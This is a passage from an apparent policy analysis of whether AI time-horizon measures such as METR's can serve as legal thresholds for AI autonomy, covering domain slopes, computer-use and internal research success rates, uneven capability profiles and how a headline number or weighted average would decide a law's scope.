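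For the best systems of mid-2024, the study's fitted curve gives a success rate of 67% on six-minute tasks and 44% on five-day tasks. By interpolation, their 50% horizon was about 20 hours. Using the study's rounder figure of 60% on 90-minute tasks, with its overall slope, gives about 48 hours. Small differences in rounding and slope therefore more than double the estimate. The 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes, even for the best systems of late 2025. A legal limit of ten hours on the 50% horizon would have covered the mid-2024 systems, but a limit of ten minutes on the 80% horizon would not have covered even the late-2025 systems.

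Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of task the best systems could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even though success rates rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. They point out that when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, even a slight improvement produces an extremely short doubling time, so they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

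The study's method may partly explain its shallow slope. When the researchers refitted METR's data, they got a slope four times as steep, which hardly changed when they left out the shortest tasks. Errors in the reported task lengths would flatten the study's slope, but the researchers calculate that the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to account for the gap.

The choice of tasks is a more serious concern. Each prompt had to contain everything the model needed, and the instructions asked for no more than 700 words, so the tasks left out opening files, working with software and going back and forth with colleagues. These account for much of the difficulty of long work, and the slope for whole jobs could well be steeper. But for written answers of this kind, the evidence against using a time horizon is strong.

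### Visual computer use

METR never tested its condition on visual computer use, because it had only overall scores. *OSWORLD 2.0*, the June 2026 benchmark, reports results by task length, which provides some of the missing detail.

The human times are rough. Two annotators timed each task independently, but each recorded only a range. The researchers took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints, so a task marked 10 to 30 minutes by one annotator and two to five hours by the other would count as about 65 minutes. Many tasks ended up with identical times.

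Full completion is a strict standard because a system must pass every scoring checkpoint in a task, and tasks average about 27 checkpoints, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best full-completion score, 20.6%, but scored 54.8% with partial credit. Newer systems appear to do better. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists 41.7% full completion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic reported that figure itself and had modified the tasks and the grading, so it can't be compared directly with the 20.6%.

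The benchmark's paper breaks down full completion by human time for several models, including these two:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Success falls only slightly until tasks take more than two hours, and then it drops sharply. The samples are small, so a difference of about 5% is a single task, but the results suggest that human time matters a good deal for long tasks and not much for shorter ones. Neither model reaches 50% in any band. To give either a 50% horizon, a regulator would have to extend the curve to tasks shorter than most of those tested, where human time seems least informative.

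The researchers also compared how difficult tasks were for people and for AI systems. They called a task easy for people if it took under 30 minutes, medium if it took up to two hours, and hard if it took longer. A task was easy for AI systems if five models averaged more than 70% of the partial credit, and hard if they averaged less than 30%. The two measures agreed much more on long tasks than on short ones. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for the models. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for the models, and 44.4% were hard. These last two percentages are consistent with a group of only nine easy tasks, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but the recorded attempts help to explain them.

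Some tasks are short for people because human sight and reactions are fast, so the time they take people doesn't reflect how difficult they are for an AI system. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the system takes a screenshot, finds the close button and clicks too late, after the advertisement has moved. Checking an edited video is hard for a similar reason, because the system sees only occasional still images while a person watches the video play.

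The models took more steps on tasks that take humans longer, even where success didn't closely follow human time. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that trends found in software only partly carry over to general computer use. A developer who made a system react faster could therefore turn many failures on short tasks into successes and lengthen its measured horizon, without making it any better at sustaining long work.

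### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty

Software passes METR's test overall, but even there difficulty doesn't rise steadily with human time. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, which found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, rests on a more general version of METR's formula. In its simpler form, this is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b f(log2 t)

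Here a is the AI system's ability, b is a slope shared by all systems, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's approach in effect assumes that f is a straight line, so that every doubling of time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of f, requiring only that it never fall as tasks get longer.

To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, the analysis split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from curves fitted to the other four. On average, the flexible curves predicted better than a METR-style straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, but for most individual systems the improvement was too small to be sure of.

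A system's horizon is the task length t at which b f(log2 t) equals a. Where f is nearly flat, a slight increase in ability makes the horizon much longer. This is the same problem as a flat slope, but limited to one range of task lengths. According to Nguyen and Fithian, systems with four-minute and 15-minute horizons differ little in their chances of success at any task length.

METR's published figures still seem to work well as a general index of ability in software, even where a literal reading of the minutes would mislead. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores a to match them, the fit was almost perfect (an R² of 0.996). A law that used the figures to rank systems would be better justified than one that attached a meaning to "15 minutes."

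Nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data. It could level off again or rise more steeply. A legislature that set a limit at 100 hours today, expecting the increase from 30 hours to be like earlier increases, would be guessing. The relationship could also differ between domains, so that the same tenfold rise in time horizon would be a small improvement in one and a large improvement in another.

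### The order of two domains can reverse

Even where the condition holds in two domains, the one with the longer 50% horizon may be the one where the system is less reliable. Suppose that a system has a horizon of 100 minutes with a slope of 1.2 in domain A, and a horizon of 200 minutes with a slope of 0.4 in domain B. All four numbers are invented. The 80% horizon is:

h80 = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

The constant 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, because a success rate of 80% means four successes for every failure. In domain A, the 80% horizon is 1.155 doublings below 100 minutes, or about 45 minutes. In domain B, it is 3.466 doublings below 200 minutes, or about 18 minutes. So the system's horizon is twice as long in B as in A at 50% reliability, but only about 40% as long at 80%.

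The two curves cross at about 71 minutes, where the system succeeds about 65% of the time in both domains. It does better in A on shorter tasks and in B on longer ones. At a success rate of 20%, its horizon is less than four hours in A and about 37 hours in B. A business that wants to stop checking the system's work would consider it more autonomous in A. A regulator worried about someone making repeated attempts at a long, harmful task would be more concerned about B.

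Such reversals are plausible between domains, since LiveCodeBench, METR's software suite and office tasks have such different slopes, but they are harder to establish between two systems in one domain. In its March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested about a dozen ways of fitting the software data and found that the fit predicted unseen results best when every system had the same slope. The slopes METR estimates for individual systems are therefore evidently noisy.

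The 80% horizons are in dispute. METR's post concludes that reasonable alternative curves could double them for recent systems. Moss (2026) argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that they are roughly ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A law that specified 80% to make sure that a system is reliable would therefore depend on a figure that specialists can't yet agree on to within a factor of ten.

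### Where a law would need another measure

For domains that fail the test, a law would need a measure other than a time horizon. For freelance programming, METR proposes the share of the available money that a system earns, or a plain average score. For video questions, it suggests the percentage correct. For office writing, a law could use the success rate on tasks of a stated length, which Mertens and colleagues prefer. For driving, METR accepts the average time between failures as a sound measure, and a regulator could use it without converting it into a horizon. For robotics, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best way to grade tasks.

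A substitute measure, such as a 70% success rate in office writing, has no common unit with a two-hour horizon in software, so a law that covers both would have to set a separate limit for each or find a way to combine them.

To run the test, a regulator also needs human times and AI results for individual tasks, or at least for groups of tasks of similar length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that carry out long tasks, notes that only a small set of benchmarks report human times directly. In many domains, a regulator therefore couldn't currently tell whether a time horizon is valid. The regulator would have to repeat the test as systems improve, since GPQA seems to have passed it with weaker models and failed it with stronger ones.

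Even among domains with a measured slope, the same time horizon can correspond to different degrees of autonomy. A system might have a two-hour horizon in both software and office writing, with a slope of 0.6 in software and 0.08 in writing. It would complete about 86% of 15-minute software tasks and 14% of 16-hour ones, compared with about 56% of 15-minute writing tasks and 44% of 16-hour ones. A person could hand over short software jobs and check them lightly, but would have to check every piece of writing, however short. A law that set a two-hour limit for both domains would treat the system as equally autonomous in each.

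## How uneven is performance within one domain?

Performance can vary almost as much within a domain as between domains. AI agents succeed without help 79% of the time when OpenAI's researchers ask them to monitor a training run (the long computation that produces a model), but 25% of the time when asked to write code for inference and serving (the systems that run a finished model for its users). A law that treated AI research as one domain would give both jobs the same time horizon.

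### OpenAI's success rates by kind of work

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, succeeded at work its own staff gave them rather than at benchmark tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), an agent gets credit only if it finishes without human intervention.

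Press reports give more of the breakdown. The rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and those for technical questions and training environments come from the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broad and others cover a single kind of job, so they may overlap.

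| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

If the typical job is equally long in every row, this spread can be roughly converted into time horizons. With METR's usual software slope of 0.6, the horizon for monitoring would be about 16 times as long as the one for inference code. OpenAI's figures suggest a shallower slope of about 0.46, because its two length bands are one doubling apart and the odds of success in October were 0.85 in the shorter band and 0.54 in the longer one. With that slope, the ratio would be almost 40, the bottom of METR's range for the gap between software and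 computer use.

The assumption that the jobs are equally long is doubtful. If monitoring jobs are usually shorter than coding jobs, length explains part of the difference in success, and the true ratio is smaller. But at a slope of 0.6, even the gap between launching a run and monitoring one, which the same researcher might do in one afternoon, would be about ninefold.

### How OpenAI estimated success and task length

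OpenAI described its method in the September 2026 report that the November update builds on. An AI agent classified past work sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would have taken a person. Its chart of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes makes sense statistically, but it probably removes much of the work that depends on judgment. It is easy to check whether an agent has fixed a crashed program, but if a researcher asks it which of three ideas is most promising, it may take months to learn whether the answer was good. The 69% for communication may therefore mainly describe messages and summaries whose success was easy to establish.

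The September report uses Epoch AI's classification of research work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Staff seldom asked the agents to choose a research program, so the success rates are weak evidence of whether the agents could do it.

Some of the recorded successes may also be wrong. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An automatic classifier could easily miss some of these mistakes. OpenAI's researchers named research judgment, experiment planning and software quality among the agents' weaknesses.

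An agent's success rate depends on whether tasks completed with human help count. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. In October, agents completed 35% of such tasks alone. If the September pattern still held, their success rate would have been more than 70% with occasional help allowed. OpenAI also said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction. A statute would have to say how much human direction a system can receive before its work stops counting as autonomous.

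### What staff choose to delegate

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. To see how large this effect could be, suppose that staff give agents only two kinds of job, monitoring and inference code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the jobs to four-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 68%, although the agents are no better at either job.

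The opposite could also happen if researchers who come to trust an agent give it harder problems of the same length, which would lower its success rate and hide real progress. OpenAI's overall figures can't show which effect was stronger.

A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same, but those tasks are less like real work. A regulator that wanted to use a company's internal data could ask for success rates weighted by a fixed mix of jobs, much as statistical offices measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. The mix would need to be updated regularly because research jobs change quickly, and each update would interrupt the series, as METR's changes to its task suite do.

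### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November 2026 update shows a similar unevenness in benchmark results. Newsroom America, summarizing coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, as well as some more open-ended ones. The exponential growth continued on verifiable tasks, whose success a program can check quickly. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for the original chart.

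The results were weaker on judgment-heavy tasks, where success depends on expert assessment or takes a long time to become clear. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and reportedly considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR's bar is lower than usefulness to its own staff. Either way, the models improved within a year, but this kind of rating can't be converted into a time horizon. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

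One likely reason for the gap is how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that led to good scores. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can score the attempts. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody can score the choice until much later, if at all.

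Checkable work is easy both to train AI systems on and to put in a benchmark, so a measured horizon tends to describe the part of a domain where those systems are strongest. METR acknowledges that automatic scoring makes its original tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. It adds, in a passage Witkin quotes, that none of the tasks involve other autonomous agents and few require careful use of a limited resource. Lee points out that in real workplaces the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

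But a task can be hard even when its result is easy to check. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes how METR also tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated from interviews and an AI model's assessment that people now need roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain, which costs about $2,500. Most of those hours go into ideas that fail.

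METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and operating costs. It estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and the AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the person above it. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%.

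At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. That isn't clearly a long time horizon, because the figure has no success rate attached and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The result does show that agents can fall behind on a checkable task when further progress depends on finding new ideas.

OpenAI's staff also see people as the main source of ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named, although models helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Infobae reports. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that people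 would keep this advantage for long. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from the recollections of employees whose company has an interest in the answer.

### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

If performance is this uneven, a benchmark may greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can handle in everyday work. Naam tries to measure the difference by estimating 80% horizons for real research work at OpenAI and at Google, using internal data the companies have published. He compares these with the horizons METR's chart would predict, which he calculates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks.

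When Naam limits the comparison to the models that the companies were using, the predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also estimates that METR's chart would predict an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best system available on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

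OpenAI's published success rates roughly support the 12-minute figure. A logistic curve through October's two length bands gives a 50% horizon of about two hours and 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. In seven months, the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%.

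These estimates are crude because each curve is based on two points and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest band. But they help explain Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The curve became flatter between March and October, so the 80% horizon fell further behind the 50% one. Anyone who looked only at the 50% horizon would conclude that performance on real work was roughly keeping pace with METR's chart.

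The ratio of 133 is probably too high. Faisal reports that the newest systems have a 50% horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier systems' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If Faisal's figure is right and the same pattern holds for the newest systems, their 80% horizon on METR's tasks is about seven to ten hours. Dividing that by 12 minutes gives a ratio of 33 to 50, in line with Naam's lower figures. The one-week figure is uncertain, but a ratio in the tens seems much better supported than one above a hundred.

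### Objections to the comparison

According to Naam, critics have objected that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks are impossible.

The objection to the index is reasonable, because Naam calculates the horizons from it rather than measuring them directly. An error in converting index scores to hours would carry over to every ratio, but the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten to remove most of the gap.

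Anthropic's possible lead could explain part of the ratio of 133, which uses the best system from any company. It doesn't explain the ratio of 33 well, because that ratio compares OpenAI's models with their own predicted performance. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures, so outsiders can't check whether its systems do better in real work.

In an investigation published in early November 2026, METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to three times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. However, Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence for these conclusions. The evidence is also indirect, because a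 faster pace of research isn't a measure of how long a task the systems can finish alone.

The two findings are also compatible, because agents that reliably finish only short jobs can still speed up research if people run many at once and correct them along the way. In October, OpenAI's researchers each used the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day, and two-thirds of them had at least four agents running at once during busy periods. A law meant to slow AI's contribution to its own development could therefore miss much of that contribution if it relied only on time horizons for unaided work.

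The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest, at least against an 80% horizon. A benchmark's designer can check that every task has a solution, but an employee may ask for something that no person or AI could do, perhaps because the data doesn't exist or the idea behind the request is wrong. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect system would succeed only 80% of the time, and any real system would have no 80% horizon. If a tenth were impossible at every length and the slope were 0.6, the measured 80% horizon would be too short by a factor of about 2.2, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.3.

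So a 50% horizon is a safer basis for comparing benchmarks with real work. On the rough figures above, the 50% horizon is about 40 hours on METR's tasks and a little over two hours in OpenAI's own work, an 18-fold gap. Some of that gap must come from differences in how METR and OpenAI define success and estimate human time. But impossible requests can't easily explain most of it.

METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than real work, and Naam credits it with trying to improve them. The disagreement is over what the gap means. Benchmarks may greatly exaggerate what AI can do, or they may measure a real ability that workplaces don't yet fully use, because employees give incomplete instructions and agents lack context that colleagues share. The internal figures are more relevant if a regulator is concerned with everyday reliance on AI, while the benchmark is more relevant if the concern is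 someone who prepares a harmful task carefully and gives the system everything it needs.

### How to draw the boundaries of a legal domain

Defining domains by subject would fit the categories that agencies and courts already use, such as medicine and finance, but success rates can vary widely within a subject. In OpenAI's data, they are 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. Dividing the subject more finely doesn't necessarily help, because both tasks would seem to belong to the "running" phase of Epoch AI's classification.

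A legislature could instead define domains by the tools a system uses. This would reflect the large gap in performance between writing code and operating a screen. It would be less useful for AI research, where an agent might launch a run and monitor one from the same command line. A boundary based on tools is also easy to cross. A system that struggles to file an expense claim by clicking through a website may manage it easily if the developer connects it directly to the accounting software.

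Defining domains by how easily results can be checked would match the pattern in METR's update but wouldn't fit OpenAI's data very well. Agents do worst at inference code, which a program can test for errors and speed, and fairly well at communication, which is harder to check automatically. Whether a task is checkable also changes over time, as it did for mathematical proofs once people could write them in Lean. And checkability has little to do with harm, since the results of both breaking into a computer and fixing a spreadsheet are easy to verify.

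Checkability is more useful as a label for the evidence within a domain. If a developer reports a 12-hour horizon based only on checkable tasks, the regulator should know that the horizon may not apply to the rest of the domain. The developer could report results for judgment-heavy work separately, even if those results are expert ratings that can't yield a horizon.

In a related proposal, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that evaluators should describe a model's uneven strengths in a "jaggedness profile", which they think would help with safety and governance. The entries useful to a law on autonomy would be those for activities that matter to the law's purpose. A legislature worried about AI systems that speed up their own development could require separate results for launching training runs and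 for designing evaluations. OpenAI's 35% would then count toward any limit on launching runs, regardless of its agents' much better record at monitoring them.

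## What happens if the law uses one headline number?

A law with a single headline number would be cheap to run and easy to understand, but whether it covered an AI system with uneven skills would depend on which number the legislature chose. The legislature could use the system's time horizon on software tasks or average its horizons across several domains.

Suppose a general agent has time horizons of 16 hours in software, eight hours in mathematics, one hour in scientific work, 30 minutes in web browsing and ten minutes in visual computer use. All five figures are invented. If the law sets a limit of four hours, the agent's software horizon and the arithmetic mean of all five horizons, 5.1 hours, both exceed it. But the geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 1.6 hours, and the median is one hour, so the law would not cover the agent if it used either of those averages. A statute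 that referred only to the "average time horizon" would leave a court to choose among the three.

### The case for one number

A single number makes it clear who has to comply. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that when a law's scope is uncertain, some companies comply when they don't need to and others break the law by mistake. The uncertainty also hurts the public by weakening compliance and increasing litigation.

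One number is also cheaper to produce. METR's 2025 software horizons are based on 2,529 hours of human attempts, which would cost about $380,000 at $150 an hour, the wage METR assumed in its NanoGPT study. An average over five domains might need a similar sum for each, and more for laboratory science, where a single task can take months. Much of this work has already been done for software.

A single limit would also be easier to keep up to date. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed change to a rule, invite comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. An agency would struggle to revise one limit at that pace, let alone several.

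### A general capability factor

The software horizon could reasonably represent the whole system if systems that are better at software are also better at everything else, and to a large extent they are. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same field and 0.68 for pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

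Epoch AI cautions that including models from a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, because a 2019 model does worse than a 2025 model on almost any test. A law mostly has to distinguish between systems released within months of each other, and the correlation among those is probably lower.

The agreement between benchmarks is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines scores from 41 of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method, which predicts each score from this formula:

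score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. METR uses the same curve but bases difficulty on human working time, while here it is estimated from the models' scores. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

They acknowledge that no single number really captures what a model can do, but use one for simplicity. This works fairly well. The formula explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability scores also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which is good evidence that the software horizon tracks general benchmark performance. No known study has made the same comparison with horizons in other domains.

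Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures more directly how much a single factor leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then finds further sums that account for the rest. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in each model's missing scores using the five most similar models, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

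The main component had positive weights on all the benchmarks that Epoch AI lists for it, and it captured about half the variation. Not all of the remaining variation is evidence of separate abilities. Epoch AI compared the other components with those it got from random data, and only one came close to standing out. Models score high on this component if they are good at agentic tasks, which involve many steps and tools, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

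The computer-use benchmark OSWorld has one of the largest weights on the Claudiness component, but it isn't among the 12 benchmarks that make up 80% of the weight on the main component. A general factor may therefore track visual computer use poorly.

How much of the variation the factor explains depends on the tests and the period. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five well-known benchmarks, and cites an earlier study of 591 models that put the share at 66%. The equivalent share on human intelligence tests is usually 40% to 60%. When Krakauer grouped models by release date and used four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% for those released from September 2024 on, by which time developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. The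 later group contains only four models, so this finding is provisional. If the drop is real, a headline number describes newer models less well than it described earlier ones.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on many of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but relying on a software number would be much less safe in a contingent one, because a developer could build a system that is excellent at biology and mediocre at programming. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

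*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability score with separate scores for abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It was much better than a one-number index at predicting scores left out of the fit. But the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and they needed extra assumptions to get a stable answer. A single number was also bound to fit badly because the test-takers included humans, who find abstract puzzles easy and expert science questions hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

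Time horizons in two domains can be perfectly correlated and still differ in length. If every system's computer-use horizon were exactly a fiftieth of its software horizon, both measures would rank all systems identically. A legislature could then set a software limit and know the computer-use limit it implied. The software number becomes misleading when that ratio differs between systems or changes over time.

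### Systems that a software number misses

Differences in capability profile look modest among the big developers' general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general index with its indices for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations did better in software and worse in mathematics than their general score would suggest, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the mathematics gap was within one point. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, so one point corresponded to a time horizon roughly 15% longer. But these comparisons are between AI models, so they don't reveal weaknesses that all the models share.

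Specialist systems are a much bigger problem. Suppose a system for biological research has a 40-hour horizon in scientific work and ten-minute horizons in the other four domains, including software. With a four-hour limit, the law would cover this system only if the headline number were the arithmetic mean, which the one long horizon raises to 8.1 hours. The geometric mean is 30 minutes, and the median and the software horizon are both ten minutes.

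US policy on training compute has already treated biology separately. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, set a temporary reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently doubted that one threshold could identify both kinds of model.

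A broad index can have gaps too. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index for the field. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a highly specialized model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own domain.

A headline number based on software tasks can also restrict too much. The hypothetical general agent would face the same restrictions when booking travel as when writing code, though it has only an even chance of finishing a 30-minute browsing task. This is less of a flaw if an operator can easily switch the agent between the two kinds of work. A legislature might then prefer to regulate the whole system by its most worrying skill.

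### An average depends on its weights

Averaging over domains requires deciding how much each one counts, and weighting them equally is also a choice. The table applies three invented sets of weights to the general agent. The office-heavy set gives 35% each to browsing and computer use and 10% to each of the other domains. The software-heavy set gives 60% to software and 10% to each of the others.

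| Average | Equal weights | Office-heavy weights | Software-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.1 hours | 2.7 hours | 10.6 hours |
| Geometric mean | 1.6 hours | 41 minutes | 5.1 hours |
| Median | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 16 hours |

All three averages fall below the four-hour limit with office-heavy weights and exceed it with software-heavy weights. Dividing the domains differently also changes the weighting, though less visibly. If a regulator split computer use into spreadsheets, email and design programs, with a ten-minute horizon in each, the agent's arithmetic mean would fall from 5.1 hours to 3.7 and the law would no longer apply.

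The arithmetic mean mostly reflects the longest horizons. Software and mathematics account for 24 of the agent's 25.7 total hours, and a tenfold improvement in computer use, from ten minutes to 100, would add only 18 minutes to the mean. A tenfold improvement in any one domain would raise the geometric mean by about 58%.

The arithmetic mean is also more sensitive to errors in the longest horizon, which is usually the hardest to measure. Suppose the agent's true software horizon could be anywhere from five to 66 hours, the interval METR gave for Claude Opus 4.6. The arithmetic mean could then be anywhere from 2.9 to 15.1 hours, while the geometric mean would stay between 1.3 and 2.1 hours. A regulator who insists on an average therefore has a strong practical reason to prefer the geometric mean.

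There are several defensible ways to set the weights. A legislature concerned with jobs could use the share of working hours in each domain, and one concerned with catastrophe could give the most weight to cybersecurity and biology. A legislature could also derive the weights statistically. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) recommend something close to this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that doesn't represent the Commission's position. They would combine scores from varied benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond and the programming test HumanEval, using weights from principal component analysis. The authority would then compare the total with a reference model's.

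Statistical weights avoid a political argument about which domains matter, but they measure how closely a benchmark agrees with the others, not how dangerous the skill is. A benchmark that ranks models differently from the rest tends to get a low weight, even though it may be the one that reveals a specialist system. Hobbhahn and colleagues would have experts from several fields oversee the choice of benchmarks and would update the method every six months. Regular updates seem necessary, since the best models now score around 95% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

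Frequent updates to the index weaken the legal certainty that made one number attractive. Epoch AI fits its index to all the data together, so a model's score can shift slightly when other models' results arrive, even if the model itself has not changed. A company whose model is near a legal limit could be in breach because of a competitor's test results. A statute could prevent this by fixing the formula for each system on its release date, but it would then apply different formulas to different systems.

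### Capability has no equal-interval scale

Averaging also assumes that the measurements have evenly spaced units. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has them. Each degree on a temperature scale is the same size. But if one pupil scores six out of ten on a mathematics test and another scores four, the first is probably better at mathematics, though the scores don't show that she is 50% better. Test scores can usually be used to rank people or AI systems, but not to measure how much better one is than another.

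Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes every benchmark follows, apart from shifts and stretches along the scale. Without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

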